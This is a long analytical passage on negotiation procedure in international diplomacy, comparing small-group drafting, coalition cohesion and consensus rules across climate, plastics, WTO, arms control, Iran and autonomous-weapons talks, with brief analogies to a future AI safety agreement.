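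Monheim's wider research has the same difficulty. It covers climate (Copenhagen and Cancún), trade (Seattle in 1999 and Doha in 2001) and biosafety (Cartagena and Montreal), and in each field it compares a badly managed meeting that failed with a later, better-managed one that succeeded. The later meetings also had the lessons of the earlier failures, so the comparison cannot show how much those lessons and better procedure each contributed.

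Monheim's concept of management also covers more than format. The Danish climate ministry and the prime minister's office were feuding, the climate minister's chief adviser resigned a few weeks before the conference, and the hosts clashed with the head of the UN climate secretariat. Interviewees unanimously named the clash with the secretariat as a crucial cause of the failure. A competent host might have persuaded the other countries to accept a text drafted by the same 28, particularly if it had given them a day to read it.

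### The plastics treaty talks

Negotiations on a treaty to end plastic pollution are a harder test of the procedural explanation, because the main dispute is about substance. One group of states wants binding limits on plastic production, while another, mostly petrochemical producers, wants a treaty about managing waste. States missed their target of finishing by the end of 2024 and met again in Geneva in August 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) counted 183 states there.

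On 13 August, the working groups closed and delegates commented in plenary on a draft by the chair, Luis Vayas of Ecuador (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 13 August 2025*, 2025). More than 80 countries rejected it, according to Down To Earth's *INC 5.2* (2025). The Like-Minded Group, as the opponents of production limits call themselves, rejected it too. *Geneva's Fractured Final Hours*, a commentary for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes the group's objections as hollow because the draft already left out the measures the group opposed most.

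Vayas then consulted members, including a small working group, and circulated a revised text at 12:48 a.m. on 15 August. Heads of delegation met to discuss it at 2 a.m. The plenary convened just after 6 a.m. and ended without adopting anything. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 15 August 2025* (2025), dozens of delegations expressed disappointment, and some complained about a lack of transparency, inclusivity and clarity.

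Geneva resembled Copenhagen in its timing, but in Copenhagen a handful of states blocked a text that most blocs wanted. In Geneva, many states rejected the chair's first draft as too weak, while their opponents would not accept the limits that might have made it stronger. More time to read the second draft would have removed one complaint, but the chair would still not have known which side to satisfy.

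Vayas later resigned. In February 2026, members could not agree on a successor by acclamation and elected Julio Cordano of Chile by secret ballot, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Cordano's plan for the year followed much of the advice that researchers draw from Paris. It included online and in-person meetings for all heads of delegation, questions sent out in advance, and a single reference document that would record progress without adding new proposals, according to The New Indian Express' *UN Plastics treaty talks regain momentum* (2026). States could also hold their own meetings if they shared the results with everyone.

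Heads of delegation to the plastics treaty talks met in Nairobi from 30 June to 3 July and in Bangkok from 27 to 30 September. According to IISD's *Chair of plastic pollution treaty talks updates on intersessional progress* (2026), the provisional rules admit observers only to formal sessions. Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026) reports that the Bangkok meeting excluded journalists and campaigners. The meetings were private, but every state could send its lead negotiator.

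Even so, some participants distrusted the process. In a note that Renewable Matter reported, France complained in June that a series of informal closed meetings had given "disproportionate visibility" to the least ambitious states. It warned that these meetings could produce partial agreements on easy issues and no progress on hard ones. A Fijian official told Renewable Matter that Pacific countries feared others would set aside production limits without openly rejecting them. A state can thus attend every meeting and still lose control of the text if the chair's agenda leaves out its main concerns.

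CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reported that, after Bangkok, Cordano thought a deal was possible in March 2027. On 5 December, countries were still divided over production limits, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Formal talks are due to resume in Nairobi in March.

A second failure would not disprove the procedural explanation. Monheim, Walker and Bluth all say that good management can decide the outcome only when interests overlap narrowly, and that no process can persuade states to act against their interests. This is sensible, but it makes the claim hard to test, since supporters can always say after a failure that the interests did not overlap. A fair test would estimate the overlap first. In the plastics talks, that would mean asking before March whether there is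 any limit on production that both the producers and the Pacific islands prefer to no treaty.

Whether absent states accept a small group's draft depends partly on what the ambitious states could achieve without the others. According to a study for the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, cited in Renewable Matter, the most ambitious countries acting alone could cut plastic production by 16–18% by 2040, compared with current trends. The cut would reach 38% if China joined, and about 45% if the undecided countries joined as well. The ambitious states could therefore act without the others, but they would achieve much less than under a broad treaty.

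### Features that recur in accepted texts

Cancún, Paris and Montreal are too few cases for a reliable formula, but they shared several procedures. One was that the organisers did not decide alone who could speak for the absent states. In Cancún, any state could join the informal meetings, while in Paris and in the Vienna setting, blocs picked their representatives. Copenhagen suggests that who makes this decision matters more than the number or variety of countries in the room, since the Danish group included members of every major region.

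States outside the room also learned about the text while they could still change it. In Paris, secret talks followed more than a week of open drafting, whereas in Copenhagen many states learned of the text and its secret drafting at the same time. Walker and Bluth recommend announcing in advance when a small group will meet and who will attend, so that others can send their main points to a representative, and reporting back if the meeting runs long. They also warn against convening the group too early, which undermines the official working groups, or too late for it to produce a result.

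Delegates accepted drafts written by the chair in Cancún and Paris, but rejected them in Geneva and refused even to consider them in Copenhagen, so a chair's authorship does not reliably predict acceptance. In both Cancún and Paris, states could trace the draft to earlier discussions and trusted the person presenting it. That trust depends partly on how organisers present the talks. Monheim advises them to "brand" their talks as transparent and inclusive, which a chair could do without giving absent states any more influence.

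Time to read the draft is the simplest of these features to provide and the easiest to lose when a conference overruns. It matters most to small delegations. The Fijian official pointed out that many Pacific delegations have two or three people, who must follow several meetings at once. An AI safety text could be even harder for them to check overnight, because a change to a definition or computing threshold might determine which countries' companies have to admit inspectors.

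## What happened to coalitions in trade negotiations?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members and decides by consensus, but much of the bargaining takes place in the *Green Room*. The term was originally a nickname for the director-general's conference room in Geneva, but trade officials now use it for any meeting that the director-general or a conference chair restricts to invited delegations. Texts from these meetings still need the full membership's consent.

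A Green Room meeting usually includes 20 to 40 delegations. The United States, the EU and other large traders such as China, India and Brazil almost always attend. The remaining seats go to countries with a particular stake in the subject and to the coordinators of coalitions, who may each speak for dozens of governments outside the room. Third World Network reported that at a Green Room meeting in January 2026, Mozambique spoke for the African Group and Gambia for the least developed countries. Both asked for listening rooms at that year's ministerial conference, so that officials could follow the small-group talks their ministers attended.

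Defenders of the Green Room consider it necessary. Walker and Bluth write that negotiators make little progress in plenary and need small meetings to trade the concessions that lead to a deal. An excluded state also keeps its veto.

Critics doubt that a small country can use this veto. By the time it sees the text, the large traders have settled their differences, and a government that objects alone may take the blame for the failure and lose aid or market access. The host can also invite the most flexible member of a coalition and leave out the most determined. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, complains in *Updated Modalities on the Revised Road to Yaounde* (2026) that many delegations at the 1999 conference in Seattle could not tell whether the members as a whole or a few powerful governments had shaped the draft texts.

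### Seattle and Doha

Ministers went to Seattle in November 1999 to launch a new round of trade negotiations, and left without agreeing even to continue talking. They launched the round in Doha two years later. The political scientist John Odell compared the two conferences in *Making and Breaking Impasses in International Regimes* (2003) and in later work, on which Walker and Bluth draw. The comparison is useful because nearly the same governments faced the same question under the same consensus rule.

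The process in Seattle was poor from the start. Developed countries mostly wanted Mike Moore of New Zealand as director-general, while developing countries wanted Supachai Panitchpakdi of Thailand, and the dispute left the post empty from May to September. The draft text ran to 34 pages of competing proposals in brackets. Charlene Barshefsky, the US trade representative, chaired the conference and warned the plenary that she might use "a more exclusive process" if the working groups failed to agree.

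When the talks moved to the Green Room, the organisers did not tell the ministers outside who was taking part or how the talks were going. They shut out Kenya, which represented the African Group, and the group announced that it would not join a consensus. The conference had already lost a day to street protests, and the organisers could not make up the time because another event had booked the venue.

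Before Doha, Moore made six trips to Africa, and ministers met informally twice without negotiating any text. In July, Moore and Stuart Harbinson of Hong Kong, who chaired the WTO's General Council, announced that they would issue a chair's text in September. Delegates therefore knew that the chair might decide any compromise they failed to reach. During the conference, facilitators reported daily on their groups. Organisers announced small meetings in advance and let other delegations send in their views. Only 6 of the 22 ministers in the Green Room came from developed countries.

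The final bargaining in Doha was still closed. When the plenary could not agree on the last draft, ministers negotiated all night in the Green Room, and the organisers then presented a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. The organisers still relied on a small group, as they had in Seattle, but they had changed who was in it and how much everyone else knew about it.

The context changed more between Seattle and Doha than Walker and Bluth suggest. They argue that it was nearly constant, so the comparison isolates the effect of process. But the attacks of 11 September 2001 came two months before Doha and gave many governments a reason to show that they could cooperate. Walker and Bluth themselves note that the United States was under less domestic pressure in 2001 and made concessions it had refused in 1999, and that members feared a second failure. The text may also have been easier to accept. Moon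 (2003) argues in *From Seattle to Doha* that ministers restarted the talks largely by ignoring the most fundamental questions.

Attempts to apply the argument elsewhere have had mixed results. Fraga (2016), in a thesis at the University of Brasília, tested three of Odell's hypotheses on the later conferences in Cancún and Hong Kong. Fraga confirmed that negotiators change strategy when their alternatives to an agreement change, and that their strategies help explain whether they overcome a deadlock. Fraga did not confirm the third hypothesis, about the behaviour of mediators, which is the one most closely related to negotiation format. Walker's centre also advised Argentina on hosting the 2017 conference in Buenos Aires, which ended without a ministerial declaration.

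The evidence that procedure contributed to the failure in Seattle is stronger than the evidence that it produced the agreement in Doha. The African Group said it refused to join a consensus because it had been excluded, and no improvement in the text would have resolved that complaint. In Doha, procedure improved at the same time as the political climate became friendlier and the American position softened, so the effect of procedure is hard to isolate.

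### How the Like Minded Group came apart

Doha looks less like a success from the point of view of the Like Minded Group. This coalition dated from 1996, according to Patel (2007), and had 14 members by the time of the conference, including India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Kenya, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. The group wanted rich countries to correct what it saw as imbalances in the previous trade agreements ("implementation issues") before any new round began. It also opposed negotiations on investment, competition policy, government procurement and customs procedures (the "Singapore issues").

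*The strict distributive strategy for a bargaining coalition* (Narlikar and Odell, 2006) examines how the group negotiated from 1998 to 2001. A *distributive strategy* aims to take value from the other side. The group's strategy was strict because it offered the rich countries nothing until they had met its demands. Narlikar and Odell conclude that the group suffered a major loss and made relatively small gains, especially on its leading issue, despite years of skilled work in Geneva.

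Narlikar and Tussie (2003), in *Bargaining Together in Cancun*, explain why a coalition that asks for a great deal and offers nothing invites its opponents to divide it. The opponents will find it easier to satisfy a few members separately. Once one member leaves, the others are more afraid of being isolated and leave too, in a "dominoes effect". A strong leader can make this worse, because smaller members may take a separate deal and count on the leader to keep fighting for the common demand.

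The wealthy members had several such deals available at Doha. The EU's trade preferences for a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries needed a waiver from WTO rules, which the group obtained at the conference. At least five members of the Like Minded Group stood to benefit from the waiver: Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda, Zimbabwe and the Dominican Republic. They therefore had good reason not to block the rest of the package. Pakistan had gained better access to the EU's clothing market a few weeks before the conference.

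These concessions fit the theory of separate offers, but they don't prove that any country left its coalition in exchange for them. The African countries had wanted the waiver for its own sake, and the EU was rewarding Pakistan for its support in the war in Afghanistan.

By the last day, India had lost its coalition and was almost alone in openly resisting the draft. Its commerce minister, Murasoli Maran, held out beyond the scheduled close and won a statement from the chair that negotiations on the Singapore issues would begin only if members agreed on their terms by explicit consensus at the next conference. The consensus requirement let India keep a veto, which other members used two years later.

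Narlikar and Odell find that another coalition at the same conference gained more than the Like Minded Group. It wanted governments to be free to override drug patents to protect public health, and it mixed demands with offers. Both coalitions faced the same consensus rule and the same Green Room, so format alone can't explain the difference. Strategy may not fully explain it either, because the health coalition also had a narrower demand and broad public sympathy during the AIDS epidemic.

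A coalition's weakness may also explain both its distributive strategy and its poor result. Steiner (2021), in *Developing State Coalition-Building*, notes that in Narlikar's own account many developing countries choose distributive strategies because they are much weaker than the other side. A coalition with little to offer can't easily propose an exchange, whatever the format.

### Why the Cancún coalition held

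In August 2003, a month before the next ministerial conference, the EU and the United States published a joint text on agriculture that would have preserved much of their farm support. Brazil and India drafted a counterproposal, which 20 developing countries signed. After Egypt and Kenya joined, the coalition became known as the G22. It later took the name G20, but it is unrelated to the G20 of large economies.

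Many observers expected the coalition to break up. Brazil and Argentina, which exported food, wanted other countries to open their markets, while India wanted to protect hundreds of millions of small farmers from imports. Narlikar and Tussie, who interviewed delegates in Cancún, heard predictions midway through the conference that the group would split in the final days, as the Like Minded Group had.

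| | Like Minded Group, Doha 2001 | G22, Cancún 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading members | India | Brazil, China and India, with Argentina and South Africa |
| Agenda | Many issues | Agriculture |
| Offers to the rich countries | None until they met its demands | Very few |
| How it handled members' differences | Combined their separate demands | Wrote a compromise into one proposal |
| Unity during the conference | Collapsed in the final days | Lasted to the end |
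| Result | Small gains and a delay on the Singapore issues | No agreement |

The two groups made similar demands of outsiders but treated their own members differently. The G22 asked rich countries for deeper cuts in farm support, which all its members wanted. On market access, where they disagreed, it proposed a blended formula and exempted developing countries from some commitments. It also supported special protection for products that mattered to poor farmers, the main demand of a separate alliance led by Indonesia and the Philippines. The group's exporters accepted less access to other developing countries' markets in return for India's help against the EU and the United States.

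The G22's single-issue agenda made compromise easier, since its members could adjust a tariff formula without dropping anyone's main demand. A coalition that combines unrelated demands can hardly drop any of them, because each one is some member's reason for belonging. A bloc calling for AI safety inspections might hold together better if it first settled who would pay for them and which members' facilities would be exempt.

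The leading members could also tolerate leaving without a deal. Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, wrote that accepting the draft would have meant using up their bargaining chips for modest gains, then waiting another 15 or 18 years for a new round. Holding out in Cancún was better than that. Smaller members were more vulnerable to pressure. The United States reportedly offered Central American countries larger import quotas and threatened to slow down regional trade integration. These countries stayed in the coalition at least partly because Brazil, China and India showed no sign of leaving, so a small country that held out would not be alone.

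The meeting format probably explains little of the contrast between the two groups, because ministers at both conferences bargained through facilitators and invitation-only meetings. The pressure that Narlikar and Tussie describe came mostly from outside those meetings, through means such as bilateral offers, rumours of division and calls to capitals. Inviting more countries to the Green Room would not have prevented calls to members' presidents.

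The G22 may never have faced its hardest test, because the conference ended before the last day's talks reached agriculture. The chair, Luis Ernesto Derbez, took up the Singapore issues first. Botswana, speaking for African countries, refused to accept any of the four, South Korea insisted on all of them, and Derbez ended the conference. The requirement for explicit consensus that India had secured in Doha strengthened the African position. Narlikar and Tussie reply that the EU and the United States had already tried to divide the G22 over agriculture and failed. That is good evidence of cohesion under pressure, but it does not show what the members would have done if offered a serious farm deal at the last minute.

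Some of the pressure worked after the conference. Within weeks, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and several other Latin American members left the coalition while seeking trade deals with the United States. The coalition's core survived, and Hopewell, a scholar of trade politics, argues that Brazil, India and China continued to cooperate closely despite their conflicting interests, and that this changed the balance of power in the WTO.

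### Seven powers in July 2008

In July 2008, the WTO's director-general, Pascal Lamy, invited around 30 ministers to Geneva and then concentrated the bargaining among seven members: the United States, the EU, Japan, Australia, China, India and Brazil. He had reason to think that a smaller group might finish the round. Seven parties make only 21 pairs, compared with more than 11,000 for the WTO's full membership at the time. The seven met for days but did not reach an agreement.

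The final dispute was over a safeguard that would let developing countries raise tariffs temporarily when food imports surged. Lamy's compromise would have let a country exceed its existing tariff ceilings only if imports had risen at least 40% above their recent average. India wanted a much lower threshold, and the United States refused. IATP, an American campaign group on farming and trade, attributes the breakdown to developing countries' fear that the deal would worsen their food security.

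Meeting in a small group could not resolve this conflict, because the seven needed each other's consent and at least two of them would rather let the talks fail than accept the other's terms. The conflict also divided the leaders of the Cancún coalition. Brazil, an agricultural exporter, accepted Lamy's compromise, while India, which wanted to protect its small farmers, did not. Their 2003 bargain had covered a list of demands, and it was harder to keep once they had to choose a specific number.

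India was also negotiating for other countries. More than 40 developing countries supported the safeguard, but Indonesia, which coordinated their coalition, was not among the seven. India would have had to answer to these countries if it lowered its demand, so they still influenced the talks from outside the room. Other absent states lost more. No African country was among the seven, and the talks collapsed before ministers reached the cotton subsidies that four West and Central African countries had been fighting since 2003.

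### Yaoundé: small groups for everyone

The WTO tried a different kind of small group in March 2026, when ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, mainly to discuss reform of the organisation. *WTO: DG issues revised MC14 modalities* (Kanth, 2026) describes six breakout groups of 20 to 30 ministers, enough to seat nearly the whole membership. The groups mixed regions and levels of development, and ministers rotated between them as the topic changed. Each minister could bring two delegates. Other members could send one person to listen to each group from a separate room, though only in English.

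A minister from another country facilitated each group and wrote a summary that named no speakers. The facilitators then reported to an evening "transparency plenary". The groups were the size of a Green Room meeting but without its selective invitations, so they could in principle have made discussion easier without isolating anyone.

Antigua and Barbuda, Bangladesh, Guyana, India and South Africa still objected before the conference began. According to Third World Network, they wrote that it was unclear when ministers could discuss the draft reform plan itself. They also wanted a verbatim record of members' views instead of summaries by facilitators.

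In *MC14 in Yaoundé*, an analysis for the South Centre, Naidu (2026) gave further reasons for suspicion. All six facilitators came from countries that favoured a detailed reform plan, although other members wanted a short plan or none. The published schedule left no time to amend the text between the Friday plenary and the Sunday meeting of heads of delegation. Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala had told members that facilitators would gather ministers in smaller groups during Saturday's breaks, but no document set out whom they would invite. Yaoundé therefore had open breakout groups for discussion and something closer to a traditional Green Room for bargaining.

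The closed bargaining went better on reform than Naidu had feared, and states that distrusted the process used it to change the text. *WTO talks in Yaounde end in deadlock over e-commerce customs duties* (Africanews, 2026) reports that negotiators emerged with a draft early on Sunday after an all-night session. *Trade: MC14 ends with no outcomes on key issues* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the draft reflected concerns from the United States, Paraguay, India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. It put the chair of the General Council in charge of coordinating the reform talks, a role that both India and Naidu had wanted to take away from the existing facilitator, Norway's ambassador.

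The reform plan then failed over a different issue. Since 1998, WTO members had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads and streaming. The United States wanted to make this moratorium permanent, and IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* explains that adoption of the reform plan depended on a deal on the moratorium. Diplomats drafted a four-year extension plus an extra year. Brazil first offered two years, then four with a review halfway through. Neither side accepted the other's version, and the moratorium lapsed. Ministers adopted smaller decisions, including one to continue negotiations on fisheries subsidies.

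In *WTO suffers fresh blow as reform push hits a wall*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, a US official described the split as Brazil and Turkey against 164 members. Since many developing countries had opposed a long extension, the number willing to block one had fallen sharply by the end. Another diplomat told Reuters that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had made delegates uncomfortable by suggesting there would be consequences if the US didn't get what it wanted. One of Kanth's sources complained that organisers had called India and Turkey to bilateral meetings before Brazil. These actions could have been an attempt to divide the opposition, but they could also have been ordinary mediation to narrow a dispute. The published accounts don't reveal what anyone offered in private.

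Outside options made both sides less willing to compromise. Brazil was using the moratorium to seek progress on agriculture, sources told AFP in a report carried by Africanews. This might once have worked. Keith Rockwell, a former WTO director, said in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times that in earlier years the Americans would have made a concession because they felt responsible for the system. In 2026, they had an alternative. AsiaOne's *US vows to seek WTO alternatives after Cameroon meeting* reported Greer's statement that dozens of countries, including nearly all major US trading partners, had separately agreed not to tax American digital transmissions.

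India was isolated again in Yaoundé, this time over an agreement to make foreign investment easier. The agreement's 129 participating members needed consensus to bring it into the WTO's legal system. Turkey withdrew its objection in the opening plenary, leaving India as the only opponent, but India still blocked the move. In Doha, India had used the same power to win a statement before letting the package through. Under consensus, a state that loses all its allies can therefore still use its veto if it can withstand the diplomatic consequences, which India could do more easily than Guyana.

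Groups of willing countries can respond by going around the veto. In Yaoundé, 66 members announced interim arrangements to bring their own agreement on electronic commerce into force. The move was still in dispute in October, when the United States criticised Okonjo-Iweala for accepting the deposit of the agreement and the EU defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026) quotes Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, as saying that month that the wider talks were stuck.

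Cameroon, the host, identified a more basic problem in a paper to the General Council in September. It wrote that most ministers leave after about two days, before the decision-making begins, and that this has happened at each of the last four conferences (quoted in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected*, 2026). The officials who stay can still object, but they have less authority to make concessions. In Yaoundé, the breakout groups filled the first two days, so many of the ministers they were designed for had probably gone home by the time bargaining over the final texts began.

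## What happened to alliances and blocs in security negotiations?

When consensus failed in Yaoundé, 66 WTO members could still prepare to apply an agreement on electronic commerce among themselves. Governments negotiating about weapons seldom have such a good alternative. A limit on a weapon achieves little if the few countries able to build it don't join, and a tariff cut rarely makes up for a military disadvantage. Each side also has to know whether the others are complying, but armed forces keep much of the evidence secret. The consent of particular states therefore matters more than the number of signatures, in both plenary and small-group talks.

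### Helsinki: a caucus of nine in a conference of 35

The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe brought together the United States, Canada and almost every European state. Delegates negotiated in Geneva from September 1973 to July 1975, and leaders signed the resulting Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. The Soviet Union mainly wanted the conference to confirm Europe's post-war borders. In return, Western governments asked for commitments on human rights, family visits and the working conditions of journalists.

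The rules gave small states unusual standing. All 35 states took part as equals, outside the military alliances, and decided by consensus. Eleven subcommittees, open to every delegation, did most of the drafting. Romania belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact but had pushed for these rules because they gave it grounds to speak for itself.

The nine members of the European Community used the same freedom to act together. They had begun coordinating their foreign policies only in 1970, and they settled common positions in their own caucus before and during the Geneva talks. The caucus included Ireland, which was outside NATO, and excluded the United States, so the Nine could hold a position it did not share. In 1974, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, who expected little from the human rights provisions, pressed the allies to decide on the minimum they would accept. They kept asking for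 specific commitments, and many of these remained in the Final Act.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, also dealt with Western governments separately. Over the winter of 1974–75, the American, French and British leaders each endorsed the prospect of an early closing summit in joint statements with him, although the Nine had wanted to see the results before agreeing to one. Brezhnev won this concession on procedure, but the Nine kept their demands on the text. His eagerness may have helped them, since he, unlike them, had committed himself to finishing quickly.

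Negotiators settled some of the hardest clauses in smaller channels. West Germany wanted the text to allow border changes made peacefully and by agreement, so that it would not rule out German reunification. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out the wording between themselves in early 1975 before taking it to the other states. The Soviet Union also wanted the text to mention each state's right to make its own laws. Neutral countries brokered a compromise that put this elsewhere in the text, because in the humanitarian section it might have excused a government from keeping its promises. Neither channel split the West. West Germany was absent from the border talks, but it had approved what the United States was asking for on its behalf.

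The caucus may get too much credit for the Nine's unity. The Nine had little to lose by holding out, because the Soviet Union wanted the conference more than they did and their own demands required few changes at home. They already had a common trade policy, so they had to coordinate on the economic section anyway. Nobody seems to have offered any of them a large reward for breaking with the group.

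The Final Act also left out the most difficult military questions. It was not legally binding, and its main military measure asked states to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. It did not limit troop numbers. NATO and Warsaw Pact countries discussed those limits in separate talks in Vienna, which began in 1973 with 19 states and ended in 1989 without an agreement. The two sides could not agree how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had in central Europe, and their figures differed by more than 150,000. The smaller negotiation failed while the larger one succeeded, probably because troop limits were a harder subject and states would have had to verify them.

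### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a majority without a vote

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-armed states and barred its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. It required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research organisation, records that 175 of the 178 parties attended the conference in New York in April and May 1995. A majority required at least 90 votes.

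The National Security Archive's *The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (2020) describes how the United States wanted the treaty to last forever, while developing countries objected to how it favoured the nuclear-armed states. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, made up more than half of the parties. They could have denied the United States its majority by staying together, but they were divided. Many favoured indefinite extension because they did not want nuclear-armed neighbours. Others preferred fixed periods, which would have let them threaten to end the treaty if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. Non-aligned ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, during the conference but could not agree on a common position.

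The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a vote that would leave the treaty's members visibly divided. According to the Acronym Institute, he found in his soundings that a majority supported indefinite extension, but most of that majority also wanted much more on nuclear disarmament. He then invited about 25 important states to private "President's Consultations". Delegations moved their senior diplomats to these consultations from the main committee on disarmament, which was open to everyone, and the committee lost much of its purpose.

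The invited group worked from a South African draft of principles on disarmament and non-proliferation. South Africa was well placed to write it because it was a non-aligned country that had dismantled its own small nuclear arsenal before joining the treaty in 1991. The Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* describes how the South African official Peter Goosen mostly listened at informal meetings beforehand to learn what other African and non-aligned governments wanted.

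Outside the consultations, Canada was collecting signatures for indefinite extension. The official record, United Nations (1995), shows that Canada submitted its proposal on behalf of 103 states and eight more joined later. Indonesia and Mexico submitted rival texts. Since 103 was already 13 more than a majority required, every government could see that opposing the extension would fail.

A secret ballot might have made that majority less certain, because a government could have promised Washington its support and then voted against it. The states never settled whether a vote on extension would be open or secret. The NonPro Archive's *The NPT Extension Conference* (2023) lists favourable voting procedures among the West's needs, along with preventing defections by its non-aligned supporters.

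On 11 May, the conference adopted the extension without a vote, together with the principles and a stronger process for reviewing the treaty. The decision stated that a majority favoured indefinite extension, which allowed opponents to let it pass without endorsing it. Several of them then spoke against making the treaty permanent. The United States, Britain and Russia also sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which Arab governments had made a condition of accepting the extension.

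The majority for making the treaty permanent existed before the invited group had finished its text, so the group is unlikely to have caused that outcome. American lobbying in capitals and the non-aligned states' own security interests are better explanations. The consultations more plausibly explain what the majority conceded to avoid a vote.

Non-aligned states received promises in return, while the treaty became permanent at once. They gave up the threat of letting it lapse and have since had trouble getting the promises fulfilled. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* reports that the treaty's 2026 review conference again ended without agreement, after the president decided not to submit a much-revised draft for adoption. States without advanced AI might likewise keep more influence over a safety agreement that needs periodic renewal than over a permanent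 one.

### Iran: six powers on one side of the table

Britain, France and Germany began nuclear talks with Iran in 2003, and the United States, Russia and China joined them in 2006. An EU representative coordinated the six and usually spoke for them. They disagreed about much else, but between 2006 and 2010 the five with permanent seats on the UN Security Council voted for four rounds of sanctions.

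The six powers stayed united despite an attempt to bypass them. In May 2010, Iran agreed with Brazil and Turkey to send part of its enriched uranium abroad. The next day, the United States announced that the major powers had agreed on a new sanctions resolution. Iran's deal did divide the Security Council, where 12 members voted for the resolution in June, Brazil and Turkey voted against it, and Lebanon abstained.

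None of the six wanted Iran to have nuclear weapons, but some also received favours. Weeks before the vote, the United States lifted sanctions on Russia's state arms exporter. From 2012, it repeatedly exempted China from penalties for buying Iranian oil. The timing suggests that side payments are possible in security talks when governments can make them in trade or sanctions relief, without giving up military capability, though it does not prove that these measures bought anyone's support.

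The hardest test of the six's unity came from secret talks between one of them, the United States, and Iran. American and Iranian officials began meeting in Oman in 2012, but the United States did not tell its European partners until the autumn of 2013. When all the parties met in Geneva that November, France's foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, publicly objected to a draft that drew heavily on the secret talks. He wanted tighter limits on a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons. The six agreed on a revised text, and Iran accepted an interim deal two weeks later.

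France was in a better position than the states that received a finished text in the middle of the night in Copenhagen, because it had time to study the draft and its partners needed its consent to present a common offer. The United States kept using bilateral talks after France complained. In 2015, the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, and the head of Iran's atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, worked through much of the technical detail together, and the whole group then approved the final agreement in July.

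The agreement had rules for handling later disagreements among the six. A commission of eight members (Iran, the six and the EU) could order Iran to admit inspectors to a disputed site by five votes, so the Western members could overrule Iran, Russia and China. The procedure would take at most 24 days. Any of the six could also start a process that would restore UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Because permanent members could veto that decision, any one of them could bring the sanctions back alone.

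This "snapback" reversed the usual weakness of consensus. In the earlier inspection example, the demand needed all three states, so a power could defeat it by winning over just one. If any one of six governments can carry out a threat, the target has to win over all six.

The common negotiating format had held the six together for years, but neither it nor the rule could keep the United States in the agreement once its government no longer wanted it. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although international inspectors had found Iran in compliance. The other five stayed and criticised the decision, but large European companies left Iran to keep access to the American market. Iran then began to exceed the limits. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected its right to do so. Britain, France and Germany triggered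 it in August 2025, and Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions that returned a month later.

### Autonomous weapons: one dispute in three forums

Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention. Most governments favour binding rules on them, but several of the countries most able to build them do not. States have taken this dispute, and wider questions about military AI, to three forums with different formats.

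| | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | UN General Assembly | REAIM summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decide | The convention's 128 parties | All 193 UN members | Any attending state, for itself |
| How a text passes | Consensus | Majority vote | Each state chooses whether to endorse it |
| Main result in 2026 | A two-year mandate to develop an instrument | A call for negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 | 35 of 85 states endorsed 20 principles |

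The convention's expert group in Geneva dates from 2016. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* explains that all states may attend, but only parties to the convention have a say in the group's decisions. Consensus has favoured the least enthusiastic party, as Underdal's law would predict. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, some parties wanted to schedule 20 days of meetings for 2023 and others wanted 10, and they settled on 10.

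The group finished a three-year round of work on 4 September 2026 and adopted its report by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, along with terms such as predictability and traceability. Consensus therefore allowed all the parties to claim a united position, but on a weaker text than most of them wanted.

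The General Assembly can pass a stronger text because nobody has a veto there. But its vote totals are a poor measure of cohesion. In 2023, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In October 2026, the count was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The totals hardly changed, but the United States had joined Russia in opposition, and India no longer voted against. The first text mainly requested a report and governments' views, whereas the second called for negotiations, so the steady support may conceal some hardening of positions on both sides.

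#### The split over REAIM

The Netherlands started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, partly to include companies and researchers. The organisers did not invite Russia. At the Seoul summit in 2024, around 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a modest "blueprint for action". In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a new declaration, and the United States and China did not endorse it, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*.

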